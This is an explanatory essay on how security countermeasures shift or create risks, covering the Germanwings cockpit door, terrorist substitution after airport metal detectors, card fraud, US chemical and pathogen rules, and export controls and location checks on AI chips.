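Regulators then decided to keep intruders out of the cockpit. The *Final Report* (2016) by BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, recounts that an American team of aircraft designers, airlines, pilots and flight attendants wanted stronger doors at once and considered the doors' safety risks small compared with the risk from intruders. International rules came to require large passenger aircraft to have a cockpit door that resists gunfire, grenade fragments and forced entry, and that pilots can lock and unlock from their seats.

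A cockpit door that nobody could open from outside would be dangerous if the pilots passed out, so American and European rules also required a means of emergency access. On the Airbus A320 that the airline Germanwings flew, the emergency access system had a keypad in the cabin and a switch between the pilots' seats.

| Action | Result |
|---|---|
| Someone outside enters the normal code | A buzzer sounds in the cockpit for one second, and the door stays locked unless a pilot opens it |
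| A pilot holds the switch at UNLOCK | The door unlocks |
| A pilot moves the switch to LOCK | The door stays locked and the keypad stops working for five minutes |
| Someone outside enters the emergency code and nobody inside responds | The buzzer sounds for 15 seconds, then the door unlocks for five seconds |
| Someone outside enters the emergency code and a pilot moves the switch to LOCK | The door stays locked |

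The emergency code is for opening the cockpit door when the pilots cannot respond. But a hijacker might force a flight attendant to reveal it, so a conscious pilot can refuse entry. The system cannot detect whether that pilot is keeping out a hijacker or the captain.

On 24 March 2015, Germanwings flight 9525 left Barcelona for Düsseldorf with 150 people on board. The captain left the cockpit at 9:30, Greenwich time. About half a minute later the co-pilot, who had a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms, changed the autopilot's target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, the lowest possible setting. At 9:34:31 the buzzer for requesting entry to the cockpit sounded. The cockpit recorder then captured interphone calls, knocking, a muffled voice asking for the door to be opened, and violent blows. The aircraft hit a mountainside at 9:41:06, killing everyone on board.

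The crash came six minutes and 35 seconds after the buzzer. Moving the switch to LOCK once would have disabled the keypad for five of those minutes, and the co-pilot could have done it again at any time. The recorder picked up no 15-second signal, as one would expect if the keypad was disabled.

The co-pilot was an insider misusing controls he was entitled to use. The door, meant to stop hijackers, directly helped him by keeping out the people who might have stopped him. Nothing suggests that it had diverted him from another plan, so this was not threat substitution.

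### Was the door a mistake?

The BEA concluded that regulators had assumed the threat came from outside the cockpit and never fully considered one from inside. They had earlier cases to consider. In 1982 a captain with schizophrenia pushed a Japan Airlines jet into the sea just short of the runway, killing 24 people. In 1994 a Royal Air Maroc captain deliberately flew into the ground, killing 44.

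But those two crashes also limit how much blame the door deserves, because in both, the other pilot was in the cockpit and still could not prevent the crash. On an EgyptAir flight in 1999, the captain got back to the cockpit and tried to raise the nose while the relief co-pilot held it down, and 217 people died. The Germanwings captain would probably have had a better chance, because his aircraft was descending steadily on autopilot.

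A similar crash had happened in November 2013. The captain of a Mozambican airliner, alone behind a reinforced cockpit door, set the plane to descend into the ground in Namibia while someone outside knocked and called. The crash killed 33 people, bringing the total for the two flights to 183. Even if an ordinary door would have saved everyone on both, reinforced doors would still have saved lives overall if they cut the chance of another attack as deadly as those of 2001 by more than 6 percentage points. That threshold seems low, although better screening and passengers who no longer expect hijackers to bargain also deserve some credit for preventing such attacks.

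The investigators reached a similar judgment without doing a calculation. They considered fingerprint readers, a key for the pilot who leaves, and moving the door so that a toilet would be on the pilots' side. They recommended none of these changes, because each would weaken security or add cost for little benefit, and they considered attacks by outsiders the greater danger.

*Impact of Security Measures on Safety*, a 2025 study by outside consultants for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, rated the cockpit door's effect on safety "high negative" but did not recommend removing it. In the accompanying survey, 93% of crew members agreed that the door makes emergencies harder to manage. The study also said the door keeps smoke and distractions away from the pilots. It suggested a system that could unlock the door if it detected abnormal behaviour by the crew or the aircraft, but warned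 that hackers might be able to break into the system.

### The second person in the cockpit

Three days after the Germanwings crash, EASA recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit throughout a flight. When one pilot leaves, a flight attendant typically comes in and can open the door if the remaining pilot does not. The French investigators thought the attendant's presence might also discourage a suicidal pilot but could not fully remove the risk. They warned that the rule could create a new security risk by letting an additional person into the cockpit.

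Many of the people who had to follow the recommendation disliked it. EASA's *Summary of survey results* (2016) covers 3,784 participants, and individual pilots supplied 86% of the answers. To keep pilots from dominating the result, the agency also analysed a more balanced group of 268, of whom 165 did not consider the measure effective and appropriate and 81 did. Objectors mentioned security, distraction and extra work for the cabin crew.

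The survey measured opinion, and there was little sign of actual harm. A European task force had noted in 2015 that airlines in many countries already used the procedure, and EASA knew of no incident caused by a flight attendant in the cockpit. Even so, in July 2016 the agency let airlines decide whether to use it after assessing the risks.

In May 2026, EASA reversed that decision. Its *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) again recommends having two people in the cockpit at all times, though this is not mandatory and national authorities may accept equally safe alternatives. The agency now gives more weight to the risk of a pilot suddenly falling ill. In February 2024, a Lufthansa co-pilot became severely incapacitated while alone in the cockpit, and the aircraft flew unsupervised on autopilot for about ten minutes. According to AeroInside's *Lufthansa A321 near Madrid on Feb 17th 2024, first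 officer incapacitated*, the captain entered the emergency code, and the co-pilot managed to open the door before the timer ran out.

EASA also cites experience in the United States, China and Japan, where two people in the cockpit are mandatory, and at European airlines that adopted the policy voluntarily. It found no new safety risks that outweighed the danger of a pilot being locked out. In its new recommendation, EASA tries to limit side effects by advising airlines not to use senior cabin crew, whom passengers may need in an emergency, and to keep anyone who is not a qualified pilot out of the pilots' seats.

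### What terrorists did after metal detectors

American airports installed metal detectors in January 1973. A 1978 study by the economist William Landes found far fewer hijackings afterwards, but that doesn't show what would-be hijackers did instead. In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, the economist Walter Enders compares terrorist groups to businesses with scarce resources. If one kind of attack starts to take more resources, Enders expects them to carry out more attacks of other, similar kinds.

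Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, tested this idea on quarterly data from 1968 to 1988. They covered transnational terrorism, which involves people or interests from more than one country. Their method, in its simplest form, is

$$y_t = c + A\,y_{t-1} + B\,p_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ lists the number of hijackings, kidnappings, assassinations and other attacks in quarter $t$, and $c$ is a set of constants. The policy variable $p_t$ is 0 before a policy begins and 1 afterwards. $B$ is the policy's immediate effect on each kind of attack, $A$ describes how attacks of every kind in one quarter relate to those in the next, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the variation the model doesn't explain. If a policy immediately prevents four hijackings a quarter and half of any change carries over to the next quarter, the eventual reduction is $4 + 2 + 1 + \cdots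 = 8$ hijackings a quarter. Because the equation includes every kind of attack, it can also detect a rise in kidnappings.

*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* reports that metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but that assassinations, kidnappings and barricade missions (in which attackers seize a building and hold hostages) increased. Stronger embassies led to fewer barricade missions in the long run but more assassinations, as diplomats could still be attacked on their way to work.

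The fall in diplomatic incidents shows that side effects can be good. Economists call two kinds of attack complements if making one harder also reduces the other. The study found both complements and substitutes.

The statistics cannot show why any particular group changed its plans, and other events from about the same time could also affect the estimate. In February 1973, for example, the United States and Cuba agreed to prosecute or return hijackers, which must have discouraged some people from hijacking a plane to Havana. The agreement and the detectors came so close together that their effects on hijackings are hard to separate, but the agreement is less likely to explain why kidnappings rose.

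### Did the total harm fall?

The detectors may have worked even if other attacks increased. Suppose they prevent ten hijackings, and the hijackers carry out four assassinations instead. Substitution is then 40%, and there are six fewer attacks. If each hijacking would have killed one person and each assassination kills two, deaths fall from ten to eight. If each assassination kills three, deaths rise to 12, even though there are still six fewer attacks.

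Something like the last case may have happened as governments strengthened buildings. In an article from NSF, the US science funding agency, Todd Sandler, Enders's co-author, concluded that terrorists who bypassed facilities and attacked people instead may have caused fewer recorded incidents but more harm to people. In an earlier paper, Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) nevertheless found that metal detectors were the most successful of four policies they examined, ahead of embassy security, tougher laws and the 1986 US air strike on Libya.

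Later work found less substitution than many people expected after 2001, when better security in rich countries seemed likely to push attacks into poorer ones. *Distribution of Transnational Terrorism Among Countries by Income Classes and Geography* (Enders and Sandler, 2005) examined more than 12,500 incidents from 1968 to 2003 and found no general shift to poor countries, except in attacks with American casualties. It did find a shift from Europe and Africa to the Middle East and Asia, especially in attacks on American targets. Enders and Sandler wrote that US security had protected the country but not necessarily its citizens.

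The study covered little more than two years after the 2001 attacks, and by then rich countries had so few transnational attacks that there were few to displace. The regional shift may also have had other causes. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq created new grievances, and terrorists who attack foreigners near home avoid guarded borders. According to the study, substitution may also not happen at all, because terrorists who value a target enough may attack it despite the extra difficulty.

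Substitution is mainly a problem for defensive measures, which make particular attacks harder to carry out or less likely to succeed. *The Trade Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) contrasts these with offensive measures, such as capturing terrorists. A group whose members are in prison cannot simply switch to an easier target, though a harsh campaign may bring it new recruits.

The evidence on all these policies is thin. According to a research summary from Public Safety Canada, there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism strategies, and some strategies may increase terrorism. Metal detectors reduce hijackings, according to the same summary, but may displace attacks. The US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions site rates airport screening "Promising" for reducing hijackings. A rating based only on hijackings would not reflect any rise in assassinations.

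### Card fraud after the chip

Card fraud is easier to track because banks record losses in money. British banks introduced chip cards with PINs in shops between 2003 and 2006. A chip is much harder to copy than a magnetic strip, but it doesn't protect purchases made online or by phone, where a thief needs only the card's details. According to the payments industry's figures, losses in British shops fell from £219 million in 2004 to £99 million in 2008, while losses on remote purchases more than doubled.

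| Losses on British cards, £ million | 2004 | 2008 | 2011 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote purchases | 151 | 328 | 221 | 400 |
| All card fraud | 505 | 610 | 341 | 573 |

Thieves also copied the magnetic strips of British cards and used them abroad, in machines that did not yet read chips. Total losses were 21% higher in 2008 than in 2004, so substitution appeared at that point to have cancelled out the benefit. By 2011 losses were 32% lower than in 2004, after more countries had adopted chips and banks had improved their online checks.

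Remote purchases made up 70% of losses in 2024, compared with 30% in 2004. Some of that increase came from the large growth in online shopping, which would have attracted thieves even if shops had kept the magnetic strip. Total losses in 2024 were higher than in 2004 in cash terms but about a third lower after inflation. Chips probably helped overall, though these totals don't separate their effect from that of the other defences banks added.

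### What a defender has to measure

To judge a countermeasure, a defender needs an estimate of

$$\text{net benefit} = \text{harm prevented} - \text{harm displaced} - \text{harm caused directly}$$

Each term is a comparison with what would have happened without the countermeasure. Counts from before and after are a poor estimate of this difference if the number of flights or online purchases has changed. Comparing losses per flight or per pound spent is better, and comparing with a similar country or airline that did not adopt the measure is better still.

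All three terms need the same unit, such as deaths or money, because a count of incidents gives a bloodless hijacking the same weight as an assassination. The defender also has to decide in advance which other targets and methods to monitor, and these are often someone else's responsibility. An airport's records contain hijackings but not kidnappings, so an airport manager would need figures from the police or the foreign ministry to find out whether the detectors had led attackers to kidnap people elsewhere instead.

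Direct harm from a defence may be too rare to estimate from disasters alone. Airlines can learn more from jammed doors and from near misses, such as the one in which a Lufthansa captain had to use the cockpit door's emergency code. In 2013, an Air India cockpit door jammed locked and kept a pilot out, although no hijacker or suicidal colleague was involved.

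## How do chemical and pathogen rules change with the threat they were written for?

A chlorine tank at a chemical plant might leak because a valve fails or because a saboteur opens it, and a thief might steal a few cylinders from the loading bay. These threats call for different countermeasures, and the amount of chlorine that should worry a regulator also differs. US officials have usually written separate rules for accidents, deliberate releases and thefts, often in separate agencies.

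### Separate lists for release, theft and sabotage

In 2006 Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) power to regulate security at high-risk chemical plants. The DHS rules, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, covered 322 chemicals. Plants that held at least a set amount of any of them had to report it. DHS used the reports, and a later assessment of each plant's weaknesses, to decide which plants were high-risk. Those plants then needed a security plan and an inspection.

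The Department of Homeland Security's *Appendix to Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2007) sorts the chemicals by what an attacker might do with them.

| Threat | What the attacker does | Amount that required a report |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Causes a toxic cloud, fire or explosion at the plant | Usually 500 to 20,000 pounds |
| Theft or diversion | Takes the chemical away to use in a weapon | 100 grams to 500 pounds for most chemicals |
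| Sabotage | Mixes the chemical with something common to cause harm | An amount that needs a hazard placard in transport |

Some chemicals are on more than one list. The reporting threshold for sulfur dioxide was 5,000 pounds for the risk of release but 500 pounds for the risk of theft. For chlorine, the thresholds were 2,500 and 500 pounds, according to CISA, the DHS agency that ran the programme. The theft thresholds were lower because a thief can take a smaller amount to wherever it would do most damage, while a release has to be large to harm people outside the plant.

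Plants also counted their stock differently for each threat. They included sulfur dioxide in fixed tanks and pipes when counting for release, but counted only what was in containers suitable for transport when counting for theft, because thieves could not drive away with a fixed tank. A railway tank car standing at the plant without its locomotive counted towards both totals.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) already had a programme for accidental releases, and DHS copied most of its release thresholds but changed how plants added up their stock. EPA counts each industrial process separately because the worst accident would probably empty one vessel, whereas DHS counted the whole site because attackers could open several. A plant with three unconnected processes, each holding 2,000 pounds of sulfur dioxide, would stay below EPA's threshold of 5,000 pounds per process, but its total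 of 6,000 pounds would have exceeded the DHS threshold.

The two agencies also disagreed about explosives. EPA put high explosives on its list in 1994 and removed them in 1998, after manufacturers had challenged the listing in court. EPA concluded that existing rules and industry practice adequately protected the public from accidents. DHS listed them in 2007 because it was concerned about deliberate attacks. Both decisions are defensible. A well-run explosives store may almost never blow up by accident, but its safety record is little help in predicting what would happen if someone attacked it.

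Congress let the DHS programme's legal authority expire on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409–1 to extend it for two years, but opponents in the Senate blocked a motion to consider the bill (Congressional Research Service, *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security*, 2023). The rules stopped binding about 3,300 high-risk plants, according to the official notice reprinted in Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Expiration Notice* (2023). According to CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the agency can no longer require reports, inspect plants or enforce security plans, and offers voluntary help instead.

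Chemical manufacturers had wanted Congress to renew the programme. Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire* cites a DHS estimate that plants had increased their security measures by almost 60%. The estimate does not include how many thefts or attacks the increase prevented.

EPA's accident programme did not depend on the expired law, but the plant with three separate processes now does not have to report its sulfur dioxide under either programme.

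### The explosion at West, Texas

On the evening of 17 April 2013, a fire started at the West Fertilizer Company in West, a Texas town of about 2,800 people. About 20 minutes after the first emergency call, ammonium nitrate fertiliser in the building exploded. The blast killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public, injured more than 260 people and damaged over 150 buildings away from the site. Two schools and a nursing home were among the buildings later demolished.

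The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016) estimates that the company's building held 40 to 60 tons of ammonium nitrate, of which about 30 tons exploded. Another 100 tons were in a railcar. The company also kept 17 tons of ammonia, a toxic gas stored as a liquid under pressure, in tanks near the building. The explosion damaged the tanks, and a stronger blast could have released the ammonia into the town.

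Officials had written rules for both chemicals, but mostly with other dangers in mind.

| Rules | Main concern | Position at West |
|---|---|---|
| DHS anti-terrorism standards | Theft of ammonium nitrate for bombs | The company reported its stock only after the explosion |
| Texas fertiliser sales rules | Sale of ammonium nitrate to terrorists | Staff knew they had to check buyers |
| EPA accident programme | Toxic release of ammonia | The company had a plan for ammonia only |
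| Federal emergency planning law | Releases of listed substances, including ammonia | The county's plan omitted the company |

DHS listed ammonium nitrate in two forms, an explosive and the common fertiliser, as Government Technology explains. It set both release and theft thresholds for the explosive, but only a theft threshold, of 2,000 pounds, for the fertiliser. DHS was therefore concerned that someone might steal the fertiliser to make a bomb, rather than that it might explode where it was stored. The company had up to 60 times the threshold, but DHS did not know about it until the explosion.

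The company's staff had learned about the same danger, and they generally knew they had to check that buyers were registered and wanted the fertiliser for farming. But some did not know that the fertiliser in their own building could explode. Many of those who did know had learned it only from the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing.

EPA required the company to assess the hazards of its ammonia. The company's 2011 plan included toxic releases, equipment failure and earthquakes but not fire or explosion. The company did not have to assess ammonium nitrate in this way because the chemical was not on EPA's list. EPA had considered chemicals of this kind in the early 1990s but put off a decision because it lacked a sound method for estimating harm beyond a plant's boundary.

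The emergency planning law also required local plans for ammonia but not for ammonium nitrate. County and state officials mistakenly thought an exemption for fertiliser retailers covered both chemicals, so the county's plan did not mention the company. The volunteer firefighters had never held a drill there and probably did not know the fertiliser could explode. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board believes that an immediate evacuation would probably have reduced deaths and injuries.

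These threat models explain only part of the failure. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, had rules for storing ammonium nitrate, but they were in a standard called "Explosives and Blasting Agents", which few people in the fertiliser business associated with their own work. The rules also allowed wooden bins if the wood had a protective coating. Another OSHA rule required the company to have an emergency plan for ammonium nitrate. The company had none, and OSHA penalised it only after the explosion. Better enforcement might have saved lives even if the lists had stayed the same.

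The investigators suggest that if the company had reported to DHS, a visiting official might have noticed the poor storage conditions. That is possible, but an official sent to prevent theft would have had less reason to look for sprinklers. Better locks would not have made up for the building's lack of sprinklers and a fire alarm, or for the wooden bins, which probably helped the fire spread.

When the report appeared in January 2016, investigators still considered faulty wiring, an electric golf cart and arson possible causes of the fire. That May, ATF, the federal agency responsible for explosives, announced that someone had set the fire deliberately and offered a reward for information. Even if ATF is right and the fire was an attack, the most useful countermeasures would still have been sprinklers, fireproof bins and an evacuation plan.

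Texas tightened its rules in 2014 and 2015. Sellers now have to keep ammonium nitrate at least 30 feet from combustible material. The state fire marshal can inspect their premises, and fire departments can visit to plan for a fire. To get a permit, sellers also had to show they had filed their DHS report, a condition that lost its federal basis when the DHS programme expired.

The National Fire Protection Association, which writes model fire codes, banned combustible materials in new ammonium nitrate stores. Its 2016 code also requires existing combustible buildings to have sprinklers and a system to warn everyone within a mile. The code has legal force only where a government adopts it, and Texas had no statewide fire code when the investigators reported.

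Federal rules changed less. In 2015, OSHA tried to apply its main chemical safety standard to fertiliser sellers that stored ammonia, but a court overturned the change the next year because OSHA had not followed the required procedure. The investigators asked EPA to add ammonium nitrate to its list. EPA left it out of its 2017 amendments and planned no immediate action, according to a later status report from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board.

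### Protecting people from pathogens, and pathogens from people

Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens use biosafety measures, such as protective clothing and filtered air, to guard against accidental infection. They also use biosecurity measures, such as locks, inventories and background checks, to guard against theft or misuse of the pathogens.

Safety and security can conflict. A sign on a laboratory door that names the virus inside helps a firefighter or a cleaner stay safe, but it also shows a thief which door to open. More often, safety and security compete for staff time and money, and a laboratory can be good at one and poor at the other.

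In autumn 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to politicians and news organisations in the United States. Five people died and 17 others became ill. Before the attacks, US laboratories had to register to transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. In 2002 Congress extended registration to laboratories that merely possessed them, and required the government to screen everyone with access. These rules are mainly about biosecurity but also include safety requirements.

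The government also paid for many more high-containment laboratories, which operate at biosafety level 3 or, for the most dangerous pathogens, level 4. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reported that the number of level 4 laboratories had risen from five before the 2001 attacks to 15, including at least one still in planning. There were 1,362 registered level 3 laboratories in 2008, according to The Scientist.

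GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) dates the start of the expansion to the 1990s and says that it accelerated after 2001, so the anthrax letters were not the only reason for the growth.

There was a good case for building more high-containment laboratories. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* describes shortages in diagnostic and research capacity. Scientists need these laboratories to develop and test drugs and vaccines, including the anthrax vaccine that later accounted for a large share of the national stockpile's budget. They can also help in a natural outbreak, so they could be worth having even if nobody attempted another biological attack.

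The main objection to new laboratories was that they could supply an attacker with material or training. It became harder to dismiss in August 2008, when the FBI alleged that a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory had carried out the anthrax attacks alone. The scientist had died before prosecutors could bring charges, so no court tested the allegation. If the FBI was right, the government's response to the attacks gave many more people the same kind of access that the attacker had. GAO noted that the case had raised further concern about insiders.

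Tripling the number of people with access raises the total risk unless the average risk from each person falls by at least two-thirds. Background checks can exclude people with a known criminal record, but they are less useful against a respected scientist who has worked with anthrax for years. In 2012 the government added ongoing suitability checks for people who handle the most dangerous select agents.

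More laboratories also create more opportunities for accidents. In 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which helps enforce the select-agent rules, sent colleagues anthrax samples they wrongly believed were dead. Dozens of people may have been exposed to live anthrax, though nobody fell ill. The staff who prepared the samples were authorised to handle anthrax, so vetting could not have prevented the mistake.

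The government knew most about laboratories that handled select agents or received federal money. In 2007 GAO surveyed 12 agencies and found that none was responsible for counting every high-containment laboratory. A laboratory working with an unlisted pathogen might be of little interest to a terrorist, but the pathogen could still infect staff or neighbours. In 2013 GAO found that nobody was assessing how many laboratories the country needed, so officials could not tell whether the benefit of one more outweighed the added risk.

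### Checks on orders for synthetic DNA

The select-agent rules mainly control access to pathogens that already exist. Researchers can also order custom DNA, and a customer might try to misuse this service to obtain genetic material from a dangerous pathogen. Many suppliers therefore compare each order with the genetic sequences of known threats. They also check who the customer is and, if an order looks worrying, ask what it is for. Most worrying orders have an innocent explanation, since vaccine researchers also need to study dangerous pathogens.

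The US government published voluntary guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA in 2010 and revised it in 2023. In 2024 the White House science office issued a framework that would require federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen their orders. It also covered makers of machines that produce DNA in the customer's own laboratory. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days and to add ways of enforcing it, but they missed the deadline. Britain published its own voluntary guidance in 2024.

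The 2024 framework relied on government funding for its force, so it did not bind a company that sold only to privately funded customers. A buyer might also find a supplier in a country with weaker rules. Governments could close both gaps by requiring every supplier to screen, preferably to a common international standard, though this would add costs for small suppliers and some delays for legitimate researchers.

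Even universal screening would not cover pathogens taken from an existing laboratory or found in nature, which need other controls. It also would not stop a trusted researcher with a plausible reason for the order, or prevent an accident after a legitimate delivery.

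## Which threats do controls on AI chips address?

A supplier of AI chips learns much less from an order than a DNA supplier, who can compare each order with the genes of known pathogens. The same chips can forecast the weather, run a chatbot or help design a weapon, so US export rules depend on how powerful the chips are, which country they are going to and who will use them.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. BIS (2023), the Commerce Department office that issues export licences, said it wanted to keep China from using American technology to modernise its armed forces. In January 2026 the government set rules for selling China the H200, a chip one generation behind the best from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. A group of Democratic senators objected that the H200 could also help Chinese hackers and manufacturers, according to Newsday.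 All these harms begin when a Chinese organisation gains use of chips that US officials want to keep from it, so the leading threat is diversion.

Chips are easier to control than software. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that anyone can copy data and algorithms, whereas chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. In 2023, fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced was a high-end AI chip, so rules can target these chips without affecting most of the electronics industry.

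An export licence gives officials a chance to refuse a sale, and customer checks help them find out whether a buyer is a front for someone else. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) lets officials review certain sales to China case by case, where previously they were presumed to refuse them. Its conditions include that shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what US customers receive, and that the buyer must screen its own customers to keep forbidden users from reaching the chips over a network.

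Export controls work mostly at the time of sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that they assume someone can check how buyers use the chips afterwards, detect diversion through third countries and prevent remote use, but provide no way to do so. Location verification is an attempt to fill part of that gap.

### What is known about smuggling

In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal described an "underground network" smuggling Nvidia chips into China, partly through sellers in Singapore, according to Fortune (2025). In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally sending China $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology, according to an NBC report relayed by Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet. The charges are only allegations, but the sum suggests an organised business.

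Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, long denied that the company's most advanced chips were being smuggled into China. But at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgement of smuggling.

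Huang also testified about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that US officials are investigating and that denies wrongdoing. He learned of the investigation in 2024. Some time later, Nvidia found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres, and in June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to the company. Nvidia therefore had a specific reason for concern roughly 18 months before Huang publicly acknowledged any smuggling.

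Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, quote Huang as saying that chips are diverted further down the supply chain. Nvidia sells chips to computer manufacturers, which build them into servers for data centres and cloud companies, which may then rent the servers to others. Huang said of the final users, "they're not my customers". He also said that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

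Huang's acknowledgement is good evidence that smuggling happens, because Nvidia had a commercial interest in denying it. The acknowledgement does not help estimate how many chips have gone to China.

### How a location check works

The simplest location check measures the time a chip takes to answer. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The server checks the signature and calculates the greatest distance the signal could have travelled:

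$$d \leq \frac{v \times t}{2}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the server and the chip, $v$ is the signal's speed and $t$ is the round-trip time. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server.

The owner can delay a reply but cannot make the signal go faster. The check can therefore prove that a chip is near the server, but it can't prove that a chip is far away, since a slow reply might come from China or from an overloaded network next door. For a server in Singapore, about 2,000 km from southern China, the results would look like this:

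| Fastest reply | Greatest possible distance | What the server's operator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | The chip is in or near Singapore |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | It is not in China, but could be in Malaysia or Indonesia |
| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | It could be in southern China |

A cautious operator might allow for links faster than ordinary fibre. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km a second, a reply in 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 km.

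Repeating the test helps honest owners much more than smugglers. A chip in southern China will reply too slowly every time, but an honest chip still has a better than 99.9% chance of at least one fast reply in ten attempts, even if network traffic makes half of its replies too slow, provided the delays are independent.

A chip that is where its owner says it is can still fail a location check if the nearest server is too far away. Suppose a data centre is 600 km from the server, but the cable between them takes a 900 km route and the equipment adds 3 milliseconds. The fastest possible reply takes 12 milliseconds, so the operator can conclude only that the chip is within 1,200 km. If China's border is 1,000 km from the server, the chip cannot pass, however often it is tested. The remedy is to install more servers near where companies keep chips.

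A more serious weakness is that the test locates the key rather than the chip. If a smuggler forwards the server's request from Singapore to a chip in China, the reply will arrive too late. But a smuggler who extracts the key can keep it on a small computer in Singapore and ship the chip to China. If every chip has its own key, the smuggler has to repeat the extraction for each one, so the protection depends on how hard the designers have made it to extract a key.

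Nvidia already uses delay, along with other data from servers, in a tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), a modest number given that the largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool at "neoclouds" (newer companies that buy AI chips and rent out their computing power) outside the United States. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no starting date. It also cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best.

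A signal in optical fibre travels 20 miles and back in about a third of a millisecond. Timing a signal that precisely is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but not to identify the building, or even the country if the data centre is near a border.

### Renting instead of smuggling

A Chinese company can use an American chip without moving it, by renting time over the internet in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. The chip stays where its licence allows, so it passes the location check. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Tim Scott, the committee's chair, citing reports that Chinese developers were using chips this way in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

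Stricter controls on shipments probably encouraged some of this renting, which would make it a case of threat substitution. But renting is also an ordinary way to get computing power, so some Chinese companies would have done it even without controls.

The Commerce Department responded in November 2026 with a rule that treats remote use more like a physical export. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, since 19 November, the rule has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Citing the risk of diversion, the rule also requires licences for advanced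 chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying US companies.

Data centres now have to know who their customers are and who owns those customers. Nvidia has started asking neoclouds for customer lists before it allocates chips, according to a report in The Information relayed by Faisal (2026) in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. These lists can help identify a customer that rents openly, but they are less effective against one that hides behind another company. Ansari also warns that a customer refused by one cloud company can split the work among several. Officials would have to combine records from different companies, and probably different countries, to notice this.

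### Where the Chip Security Act stands

The Chip Security Act would require checks on chips after they are sold. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. In July, there was a move to include it in the annual defence bill, along with two other measures aimed at China (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

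Scott's approval was the last needed, and it came on the day of Huang's hearing. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that leaders of both chambers had already agreed to include the three measures. They had not yet released the final text, and the Chip Security Act was not law. The other two measures are the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and address remote access, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips.

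The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would not necessarily require location signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a definition broad enough to include "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved site. The Commerce Department would choose among the methods and have up to a year to impose a requirement. Rehman argues that inspections should instead be random or at very short notice, because an owner who knows the date can prepare.

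That objection is sound, and random inspections could be cheap. Suppose a company has sold 100 of its 1,000 chips to a smuggler. If an inspector arrives unannounced and asks to see 30 chips, chosen at random by serial number, there is about a 96% chance that at least one will be missing. Such inspections need no new hardware, but they need permission to enter foreign data centres.

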